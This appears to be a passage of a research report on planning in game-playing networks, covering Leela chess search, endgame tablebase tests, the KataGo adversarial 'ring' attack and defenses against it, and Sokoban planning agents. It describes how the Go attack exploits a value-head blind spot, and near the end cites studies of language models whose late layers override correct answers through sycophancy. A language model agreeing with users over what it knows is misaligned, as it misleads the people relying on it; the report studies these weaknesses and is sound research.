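The full Leela engine runs its network inside a tree search, so researchers can keep the weights fixed and see which errors disappear when they turn the search on. Tree search runs the network on positions that might arise later in the game, whereas the extra thinking steps in Sokoban let the DRC work longer on the same position.

### How search finds a move the network ranks low

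In the tree search described earlier, the program always follows the move with the highest score, which is the move's average result so far plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves with few visits and for moves with a high prior, which is the probability the policy head assigns to the move. The value head evaluates each new position the program reaches, unless the game has ended there. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

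A move with a low prior can wait a long time for its first visit. Suppose a safe move has a prior of 40% and an average result of 0.1, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A winning sacrifice has a prior of *P* and no visits yet, so the program gives it a provisional value of, say, −0.2. After *N* visits to the safe move, and ignoring all other moves, the scores are

safe move: 0.1 + 1.745 · 0.40 · √N / (1 + N)

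sacrifice: −0.2 + 1.745 · P · √N,

where 1.745 is Leela's default setting for the size of the bonus. If *P* is 16%, about the median for forgotten puzzles, the program first tries the sacrifice after 5 visits to the safe move. At 2% it takes 110 visits, and at 1% about 370.

If the value head rates the position after the sacrifice as winning, the sacrifice's average value jumps and it gets most of the remaining visits. It still has to overtake the safe move's visit total, so a late start roughly doubles the search needed. If the value head rates the position as lost, the sacrifice gets few further visits, even if the win is only a move or two deeper.

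### Forgotten puzzles with a search budget

Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's engine with its default settings on the forgotten and the solved puzzles. They compared the normal network with a version whose policy comes from layer 13, before the last layer rejects many correct moves. Both versions use the normal value head. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move, by the number of positions it may examine.

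| Puzzles and policy | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten, layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved, final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved, layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

Searching eight positions is enough to recover more than half of the forgotten puzzles. Search is so effective because the value head nearly always rates the position after the correct move above the position after Leela's choice, so search usually corrects the policy head's mistake once it tries the right move.

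This recovery takes more search with the last layer's policy. The engine then needs 32 positions to do about as well as the layer 13 version does with 8. On solved puzzles, the last layer helps mostly when there is little or no search. With 32 positions, the layer 13 version fails only 0.4% of these puzzles.

A few errors remain even with search. The normal engine does not find the solution to 71 forgotten puzzles at any of these budgets, compared with 38 for the layer 13 version. In the separate test that computed Leela's training target, the search failed to favor the solution in 49 forgotten puzzles, although Stockfish confirms that all 49 solutions win. In most of these, the value head rates the position after the correct move as losing, so the search visits it only a few times.

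### Endgames with exact answers

For most chess positions, nobody knows the best move with certainty, but computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every endgame position with up to seven pieces and stored the results in tables. The master's thesis *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021) used these tables to count the mistakes of Leela networks that are now several generations old.

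Haque counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Moves that only delayed a win did not count. The test left out positions where every legal move leads to the same result. The table shows the share of positions in which the stronger of two networks made a mistake, for each number of search simulations.

| Endgames | No search | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
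| Three pieces | 0.0092% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four pieces | 0.2306% | 0.0034% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
| Five pieces | 1.8573% | 0.0857% | 0.0516% | 0.0278% |

The five-piece row covers a 1% sample of one endgame, in which a king, queen and rook play against a king and queen. In the four-piece row, which covers about 20.6 million positions, the network alone made 47,581 mistakes, and 1,600 simulations reduced them to 89.

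Haque also tested a weaker network from early in training, which made about two million mistakes on the four-piece positions. Search with 1,600 simulations reduced that to almost 80,000, still more than the strong network made without any search.

The network also makes different kinds of mistakes with and without search. Haque sorted the positions by how many moves away the relevant checkmate is. Without search, the network made more mistakes at distances that were rare among the positions, even when the checkmate was close. This suggests that the network is weak in unusual positions, including easy ones. With 400 simulations, most of the mistakes in easy positions disappeared, and the remaining mistakes were mainly in positions with a distant checkmate.

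Sometimes search replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn two squares. Both pawns become queens, but White's queen then checks the black king along the first rank and captures the black queen behind it when the king moves.

The policy head ranks the pawn push first, but with 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations the engine plays a king move that only draws. The value head rates the early positions on the winning line as nearly drawn, and its estimate rises above 0.99 only near the end of that line. The search reaches those late positions after about 2,200 simulations and switches to the pawn push after about 2,700.

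In a more extreme example, a five-piece position, the engine chooses a winning move with up to 36 simulations, a drawing move with 37 to 80,187, and a winning move again with more than that.

Search very rarely replaces a correct policy move with a wrong one. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions where this happens at all three search budgets, about a fifth of the 89 mistakes left at 1,600 simulations. Search fixes nearly all of the policy head's mistakes, and some of the remaining errors come from the value head.

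### How strong a network can be without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate the chess engine Stockfish 16. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The transformer learned to predict these estimates. In a full game, it scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without searching the moves that could follow.

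They compared it with Stockfish and with two engines. They ran each of the two engines with its policy head's top-ranked move, with a move chosen using only the value head, and with a tree search of 400 simulations. The puzzles were the same 10,000 that Sandmann and colleagues later used for steering, and a player had to find every move of the solution to solve one.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
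|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Ruoss and colleagues call this Leela network convolutional, but it is probably the transformer that Sandmann and colleagues studied, because the name, dimensions and puzzle score match.

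Leela gains 566 rating points from 400 simulations, enough to score about 96% against its own policy head. Its failure rate on puzzles falls from 11.4% with the policy head to 4.1% with the value head and 0.4% with search. Much of the improvement on puzzles therefore seems to need only a judgment of the position after each move, which is a small step toward search but involves no long calculation.

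Without search, the Stockfish-trained transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, that people often resign lost games, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

The transformer is 412 points weaker in the tournament than Stockfish, the engine it imitated, and fails 4.6% of puzzles, compared with Stockfish's 0.2%. It also has trouble finishing winning games. In training, every forced mate counted as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty. When the transformer rates several winning moves equally, it may start one plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw the game.

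Part of this failure comes from the training labels. Ruoss and colleagues worked around it by using Stockfish to choose the move when the transformer's top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so the bot had some help from a search engine in finishing won games. They also added a rule to avoid immediate draws by repetition, which the transformer cannot detect because its input leaves out earlier positions.

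### Beating a Go program that searches

All these comparisons use ordinary games, puzzles or endgames. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether search also protects a program from an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. They attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Like Leela, KataGo combines Monte Carlo tree search with a network that has policy and value heads.

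The attacker, a second program, learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker first builds a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring, which wins the game. People can easily see the danger. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs.

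| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is stronger than the best human players in normal games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last two win rates are imprecise, since 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that more search makes KataGo harder to beat but does not make it safe.

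One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Exploiting the weakness therefore does not require a sequence of moves that only a computer could find. Many professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, and KataGo's very high success rate against ordinary opponents had not revealed it.

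### Why search misses the capture

In games KataGo loses to the attacker, its value head estimates a more than 99% chance of winning for most of the game. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo can remain confident many moves after its loss has become inevitable.

Search runs the same value head on every new position, so the error appears throughout the tree. An invented example shows how expensive this can be. Suppose the capture takes four accurate moves by the attacker, KataGo's replies are the expected ones, and the value head rates every position before the capture as equally good for KataGo. With no difference in value, the search divides its visits among the attacker's moves roughly in proportion to their priors. If each of the four moves has a prior of 5%, the share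 of visits that reaches the capture is

0.05⁴ = 0.00000625, or one in 160,000.

A search with 4,096 visits would probably miss the capture, while one with a million visits would reach it about six times. If the capture required one more accurate move, the search would need 20 times as many visits. A person avoids this search by looking at the ring and counting the empty points next to it.

The search also has to find the capture early enough for KataGo to prevent it. Once the search reaches the bad result, the average value of KataGo's earlier moves in that line falls, and the search uses more visits to check the line. If the ring can no longer escape by then, KataGo evaluates the position accurately, but the game is already lost.

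In most forgotten chess puzzles, the value head evaluates the position correctly as soon as the correct move has been played, so a few search visits can fix the error. In the pawn endgame, the value head is wrong for most of a long line, and the engine needs thousands of visits. KataGo's value head misjudges a whole family of positions, and its opponent deliberately steers the game into them.

### Training KataGo to resist the attack

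KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such a ring. By May 2023, the network beat the original attacker almost every time, even with little or no search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further. It won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. The attacker still captured a ring, but in a slightly different way.

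Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own method, which by then had run for much longer. A new ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536 visits according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR AI. A different attack, which makes KataGo give away two stones for nothing, won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective with more search. The developers added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training. Another attack, with a larger ring, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

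For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in alternation for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had met, usually with as few as 16 visits. The last attacker, trained against the finished defense, still won 42% of games against KataGo at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained separately, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so a moderate amount of search was a good defense against it. How much search helps depends on the attack, and a defender cannot know in advance which attack it will face.

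The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from combining information only between neighboring points. The transformer plays at about the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits. An adapted ring attack still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, so the weakness does not require a convolutional network.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play. A program that trains only against itself faces opponents that share its blind spot, so neither side tries to capture the ring and the value head gets little evidence that the ring is in danger. Their alternating training supplied such evidence, but each attacker covered only a narrow set of shapes, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. They propose generating attacks with less computation, or training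 against a varied population of opponents. The version published in 2025 still reports that none of the three defenses withstood attackers trained specifically against it.

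## Does internal planning make an agent reach its goal reliably?

People often expect a system that plans to reach its goal reliably, because it can foresee a trap and can plan again when something goes wrong. This expectation rests on four premises:

- **Formation.** The agent forms a plan in the situation it is in.
- **Correctness.** The plan would reach the goal, and this is true across the relevant situations.
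- **Control.** The plan determines the agent's actions.
- **Repair.** When a disturbance spoils the plan, the agent changes it in time.

If all four hold in a situation, the agent succeeds there. Its failure rate therefore can't exceed the sum of the rates at which the premises fail. If each premise fails in 5% of situations, the agent succeeds in at least

1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 80%

of them. It may do better, because several premises can fail in the same situation and because an agent can also succeed without a plan, as a thermostat does. A false premise doesn't prove that the agent will fail, but it removes planning as a reason to expect success.

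### Forming a plan

The DRC forms plans even in some levels unlike those it trained on. Bush and colleagues show that it plans routes for five or six boxes, although every training level had four. The network mainly fails to form plans over long distances, where the signal fades after 10 to 15 squares. In some levels with no player on the board, it also forms a plan and then loses it completely many steps later.

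The evidence for Leela covers fewer situations. Researchers have found look-ahead, up to about seven moves deep, in most of the hard puzzles they selected. Nobody has measured how often it occurs in ordinary positions, so we don't know whether this premise holds for a typical move.

### Getting the plan right

An agent can form a plan and act on it even when the plan is wrong. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which a box stands near the entrance to a corridor, right beside a target, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The network fails all 200 levels when it has to move immediately, but solves the vast majority when it gets a few thinking steps first.

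In a similar set of levels, the researchers varied the length of the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one step at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14. The probe's readings suggest that longer corridors require more steps because the planned route grows backward from the far end, and the network changes its plan for the near box only when that route reaches the entrance.

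The researchers then corrected the network's plan in the 200 levels by writing a direction into its memory, either for the player's step into the corridor or for a push that moves the near box out of the way. Without any thinking steps, the network could then solve levels that it otherwise always failed. Writing in the step was highly successful in layer 2, where writing in the push did no better than an edit with a random probe. In layer 3, the push worked much better than the step. So in these levels, the network can carry out a correct plan if it gets one, and it fails because its own plan is still wrong when it has to act.

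The network can correct some conflicts between boxes. In five levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate, it first plans to push two boxes to the same target and then sends one elsewhere. It therefore has some way to resolve the kind of conflict that defeats it in the box-swapping level, but five chosen examples don't show how often this works.

The large human-made levels provide the best evidence that the DRC's plans stay correct outside its training. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that it solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes of a training level. A network that had only memorized familiar 10×10 arrangements could not have done this. But the DRC failed most of the large levels, so its method carries over to larger boards but is much less reliable there.

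Explicitly predicting outcomes doesn't guarantee a correct plan either. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose model predicts the states a plan will lead to and evaluates the outcome. In one case, the model predicts that the chosen plan will succeed, but the plan fails when the agent carries it out. In a Sokoban level, the agent stops with only two of the four boxes on targets. The paper presents these cases as examples of failure, so they don't give an error rate.

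### From plan to action

The DRC meets the control premise well. In their paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the network's next action by editing these channels at 10,000 points in play. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, and edits to the channels that spread the next move across the board succeeded in 99.7%. Edits to the player channels succeeded in only 53.2%, partly because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included pushes.

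In Leela, control fails more often. By the earlier estimate, later layers reject a correct solution in about 39% of the general puzzles that Leela fails. The rest are failures of formation or correctness. Sandmann and colleagues report that 57% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. This pattern hurts reliability more than scattered errors at the same rate would, because the network will keep failing in the same kind of position.

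Stronger control isn't always better, because an agent also needs a way to avoid following a wrong plan. The DRC tends to ignore edits that would trap a box, and Leela's last layer rejects many unsound sacrifices along with some sound ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 plans are correct, and that a final check rejects 5% of the correct plans and 60% of the wrong ones. The check then rejects 4.5 correct plans and 6 wrong ones. If rejecting a correct plan always leads to failure, the check raises the success rate only when the agent finds a working alternative for more than three quarters of the wrong plans it rejects (4.5 / 6 = 75%).

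### Repairing the plan

The DRC usually recovers when researchers stop using edits to force a bad plan on it, although Taufeeque and colleagues don't report a recovery rate. In the nearly empty level mentioned earlier, it switched to a simpler route on the first step after the edits stopped.

Bush and colleagues changed the board and left the network unaltered. In five levels, they added a wall during play that blocked a box's planned route, and the network planned another route each time. In five other levels, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the network switched to it in only three. They suspect that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones.

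The way the network erases dead ends suggests why it adapts better to new walls than to removed ones. A new wall weakens the path it blocks, but removing a wall doesn't weaken the existing path, which continues to suppress the alternatives. This does little harm to reliability, because the network only wastes steps if it misses a shortcut, whereas it may never finish if it misses a new wall. But this evidence comes from ten chosen examples, and a proper test would add and remove walls at random in ordinary levels.

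The DRC also has to correct its plan before the next irreversible push, because no new plan can help once a push has trapped a box. It has only three ticks per move to make the correction.

Leela analyzes each position from scratch and stores no plan between moves, so an unexpected reply can't leave it following an outdated plan. But it repeats the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, and a good plan found on one move doesn't carry over to the next.

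### Which premise each failure breaks

The known failures break different premises:

| Failure | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| DRC: the path fades in a long corridor | Formation |
| DRC: an early push blocks another box | Correctness, because the plan is unfinished |
| DRC: two boxes keep swapping on one target | Correctness, then repair |
| DRC: a longer route wins over a shorter one | None if the box arrives; correctness if the route blocks another box |
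| DRC: the old route stays after a wall disappears | Repair, at the cost of extra steps |
| Leela: no layer finds the solution | Formation or correctness |
| Leela: later layers reject the solution | Control |
| KataGo: the search misses the capture of a ring | Correctness, because the value head misjudges the position |

The box-swapping level fits two premises because the network starts with a bad plan and never settles on a different assignment of boxes to targets, even though it sees the result of every push.

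Nobody has sorted a random sample of the DRC's failures in this way. Researchers could take medium levels that it fails, compute a solution to each with a search program, and write that solution into the path channels. If the network then solved the level, the original failure came from its plan. If it didn't follow the solution, control had failed. The path channels seem able to hold only about two pushes for each square, one sooner and one later, so the test would have to leave out solutions that need more.

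### Comparing the DRC with a network that has no memory

One could estimate how much planning contributes by comparing a network that plans with one that doesn't. The ResNet is a poor choice for the non-planning network because it also holds a plan that a probe can read, even though it has no memory between moves and can't use extra thinking steps. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on the ResNet that reached an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the DRC's 86.4%. The ResNet builds this plan within a single pass, mostly in its early and middle layers.

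The two F1 scores are not directly comparable because the ResNet's comes from medium levels and the DRC's from hard ones. The ResNet's probe also reads 1,024 numbers for each square, compared with 192 for the DRC's. When the researchers limited the probe to one layer of the ResNet, its best score was 63.9%. The paper describes the ResNet's plan as causal but reports only probe results for it, with no interventions.

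A high F1 score means only that the network follows its plan, which may be a bad one. The ResNet could therefore have a plan about as readable as the DRC's and still solve far fewer levels.

The table gives the share of levels each network solved at four points in training.

| Training steps | ResNet, unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC, unfiltered | DRC, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 18.6% | 95.4% | 47.9% |
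| 500 million | 93.1% | 39.7% | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% | 99.3% | 76.6% |

At the end of training, the DRC solves 17.2 percentage points more of the medium levels than the ResNet, partly because it is better at Sokoban in general, including on easy levels. It is fairer to compare the ResNet after 2 billion training steps with the DRC after 500 million, since both solve 97.9% of unfiltered levels. On medium levels, this ResNet solves 59.4% and this DRC solves 66.6%, a gap of 7.2 points.

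Even this smaller gap is uncertain. The ResNet after 1 billion steps and the DRC after 100 million also match on unfiltered levels, at 95.4%, but on medium levels that ResNet is slightly ahead, with 50.0% against 47.9%. The unfiltered test set has only 1,000 levels, so a score of 97.9% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. In the second half of its training, the ResNet gained almost four points on medium levels for every point on unfiltered ones, so a small error in the match could account for several points of the gap. The researchers conclude that networks with similar results on easier sets also perform similarly on harder ones.

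The DRC's clearest advantage is that it learns from less experience. It needed a quarter as many training steps as the ResNet to reach 97.9% on unfiltered levels, and a tenth as many to reach 95.4%. The obvious explanation is that the DRC is recurrent, so it reuses its layers and keeps its memory from one move to the next.

These gaps measure the effect of recurrence, but only roughly, because the networks also differ in size and layer arrangement. They don't measure the effect of planning, since both networks appear to plan. Training a DRC whose memory is wiped after every move would test the effect of memory more cleanly. Testing the effect of planning would require a network that learned to play without forming plans, and it isn't clear how to train one without also making it worse in other ways.

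### What ablation and thinking time measure

Ablation seems more direct because it removes the planned paths from a network that already uses them. In the memory experiment described earlier, erasing the stored paths cut the DRC's solve rate on medium levels to about 32%, so the network depends heavily on them.

The figure may overestimate what planning contributes, because the DRC never learned to play without its stored paths. The ResNet, which had to learn without memory, solves 59.4% of the same levels, so some of the damage comes from removing something the DRC had learned to rely on. The figure may also underestimate planning's contribution, because the ablated network recomputes its path channels from the current picture at every move. It can therefore still plan a few squares ahead, and some of the remaining 32% probably depends on this.

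Gains from thinking time measure only how much the network improves if it computes for longer before it moves. A network that doesn't plan may gain nothing, and a perfect planner that finishes within its first three ticks would gain nothing either. The gain is small on medium levels and very large on the corridor levels, and neither figure measures how much planning contributes to Sokoban in general. The gains do show that many failures come from unfinished plans and disappear with more thinking time, without any change to the weights.

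### Three readings of the evidence

One reading is that planning and robust outcomes are separate properties. The best argument for it is that in many of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's look-ahead works and even puts the correct move first, but Leela plays something else. Conversely, a thermostat keeps a room near its target temperature fairly reliably without any plan. If so, researchers should find networks with equally good plans but very different reliability, and better look-ahead alone should leave most forgotten puzzles unsolved. Planning doesn't guarantee reliability, but the two are related, since correcting the DRC's plan in the corridor levels turned failures into successes.

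Another reading is that these networks are weak or narrow planners. The DRC is small, trained on boards of one size, and usually has to act before its plan is complete. Extra time and stronger path signals fix many of its failures, and Leela's outside search solves nearly all the forgotten puzzles. If this reading is right, failures should become steadily rarer as planners get more range, more computation and more varied training, and writing correct solutions into the DRC's memory should let it solve most of the levels it now fails. The main evidence against this reading is KataGo, which remains vulnerable after searching millions of positions. One could reply that KataGo is also a flawed planner, whose plans are bad because its value head misevaluates the ring, but if every failure counts as weak planning, the reading no longer predicts anything.

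It is also possible that learned heuristics determine most moves and that planning matters mainly in unusual positions. For the DRC, the best argument is that much of its skill on medium levels came after a central part of its planning mechanism had appeared. Taufeeque and colleagues' paper on path channels found that the winner-takes-all pattern, which lets one direction suppress another, was in place after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. The DRC's solve rate on medium levels rose by almost 29 percentage points after the first 100 million steps, while the benefit of extra thinking time on those levels shrank.

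That timing could also mean that the same planning mechanism improved, since the connections behind the winner-takes-all pattern continued to strengthen after 19 million steps. Heuristics and planning are also hard to separate inside the DRC, where a preference for straight paths is both a heuristic and part of how the network plans.

If the heuristics reading is right, removing look-ahead should barely affect ordinary play, and failures should depend more on how rare a position was in training than on how far ahead the solution lies. Leela fits these predictions better than the DRC does. Look-ahead seems less common in Leela's ordinary positions, and older Leela networks without search made more mistakes in rare types of endgame, even when checkmate was close. But without its stored paths, the DRC solves fewer than half as many medium levels. The idea of a capable but narrow planner explains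 more of the DRC's known failures.

### How far two game networks generalize

The box-swapping level and the forgotten puzzles each show that internal planning doesn't always produce reliable behavior. We can't tell from two game networks how often other systems fail in the same way.

The Sokoban results extend beyond a single network. Besides the replication on four other training seeds, Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet and in DRCs with other numbers of layers and ticks. They also report evidence from preliminary probes of planning in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

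Sokoban is also unusually well suited to the planning method the DRC learned. Boxes and targets are obvious places to start a path from either end, the network sees the whole board, and every push has a predictable result. Most tasks lack at least one of these features. In a task without clear end points, a network might learn a different method with different weaknesses, or not learn to plan at all.

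Sandmann and colleagues can't tell whether the late reversals in the chess network Leela come from chess itself, from the way Leela normalizes its activations, or from something common to neural networks. All of Leela's transformers normalize activations the same way, so researchers can't yet compare two otherwise similar chess networks that normalize differently.

Late reversals may not be unique to chess networks. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies that found similar reversals in language models. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2024) reported that wrong examples in a prompt can make late layers override a correct answer that is readable in earlier layers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Keyu Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar reversal to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Both studies support the idea that a network can hold a correct answer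 and output another, but they don't show that the models planned or that a preference for safe choices caused the reversals.

Sandmann and colleagues suspect that such a preference could be harder to correct in models that learn to reason by sampling chains of thought. Unlike Leela's search, sampling gives no growing bonus to neglected options. If a model produces a correct chain in one of every 1,000 attempts, 16 samples will include at least one with a probability of only

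1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

Training would then rarely reward the correct chain. The chess experiments can't show how often a model's preferences make correct chains that rare in practice.
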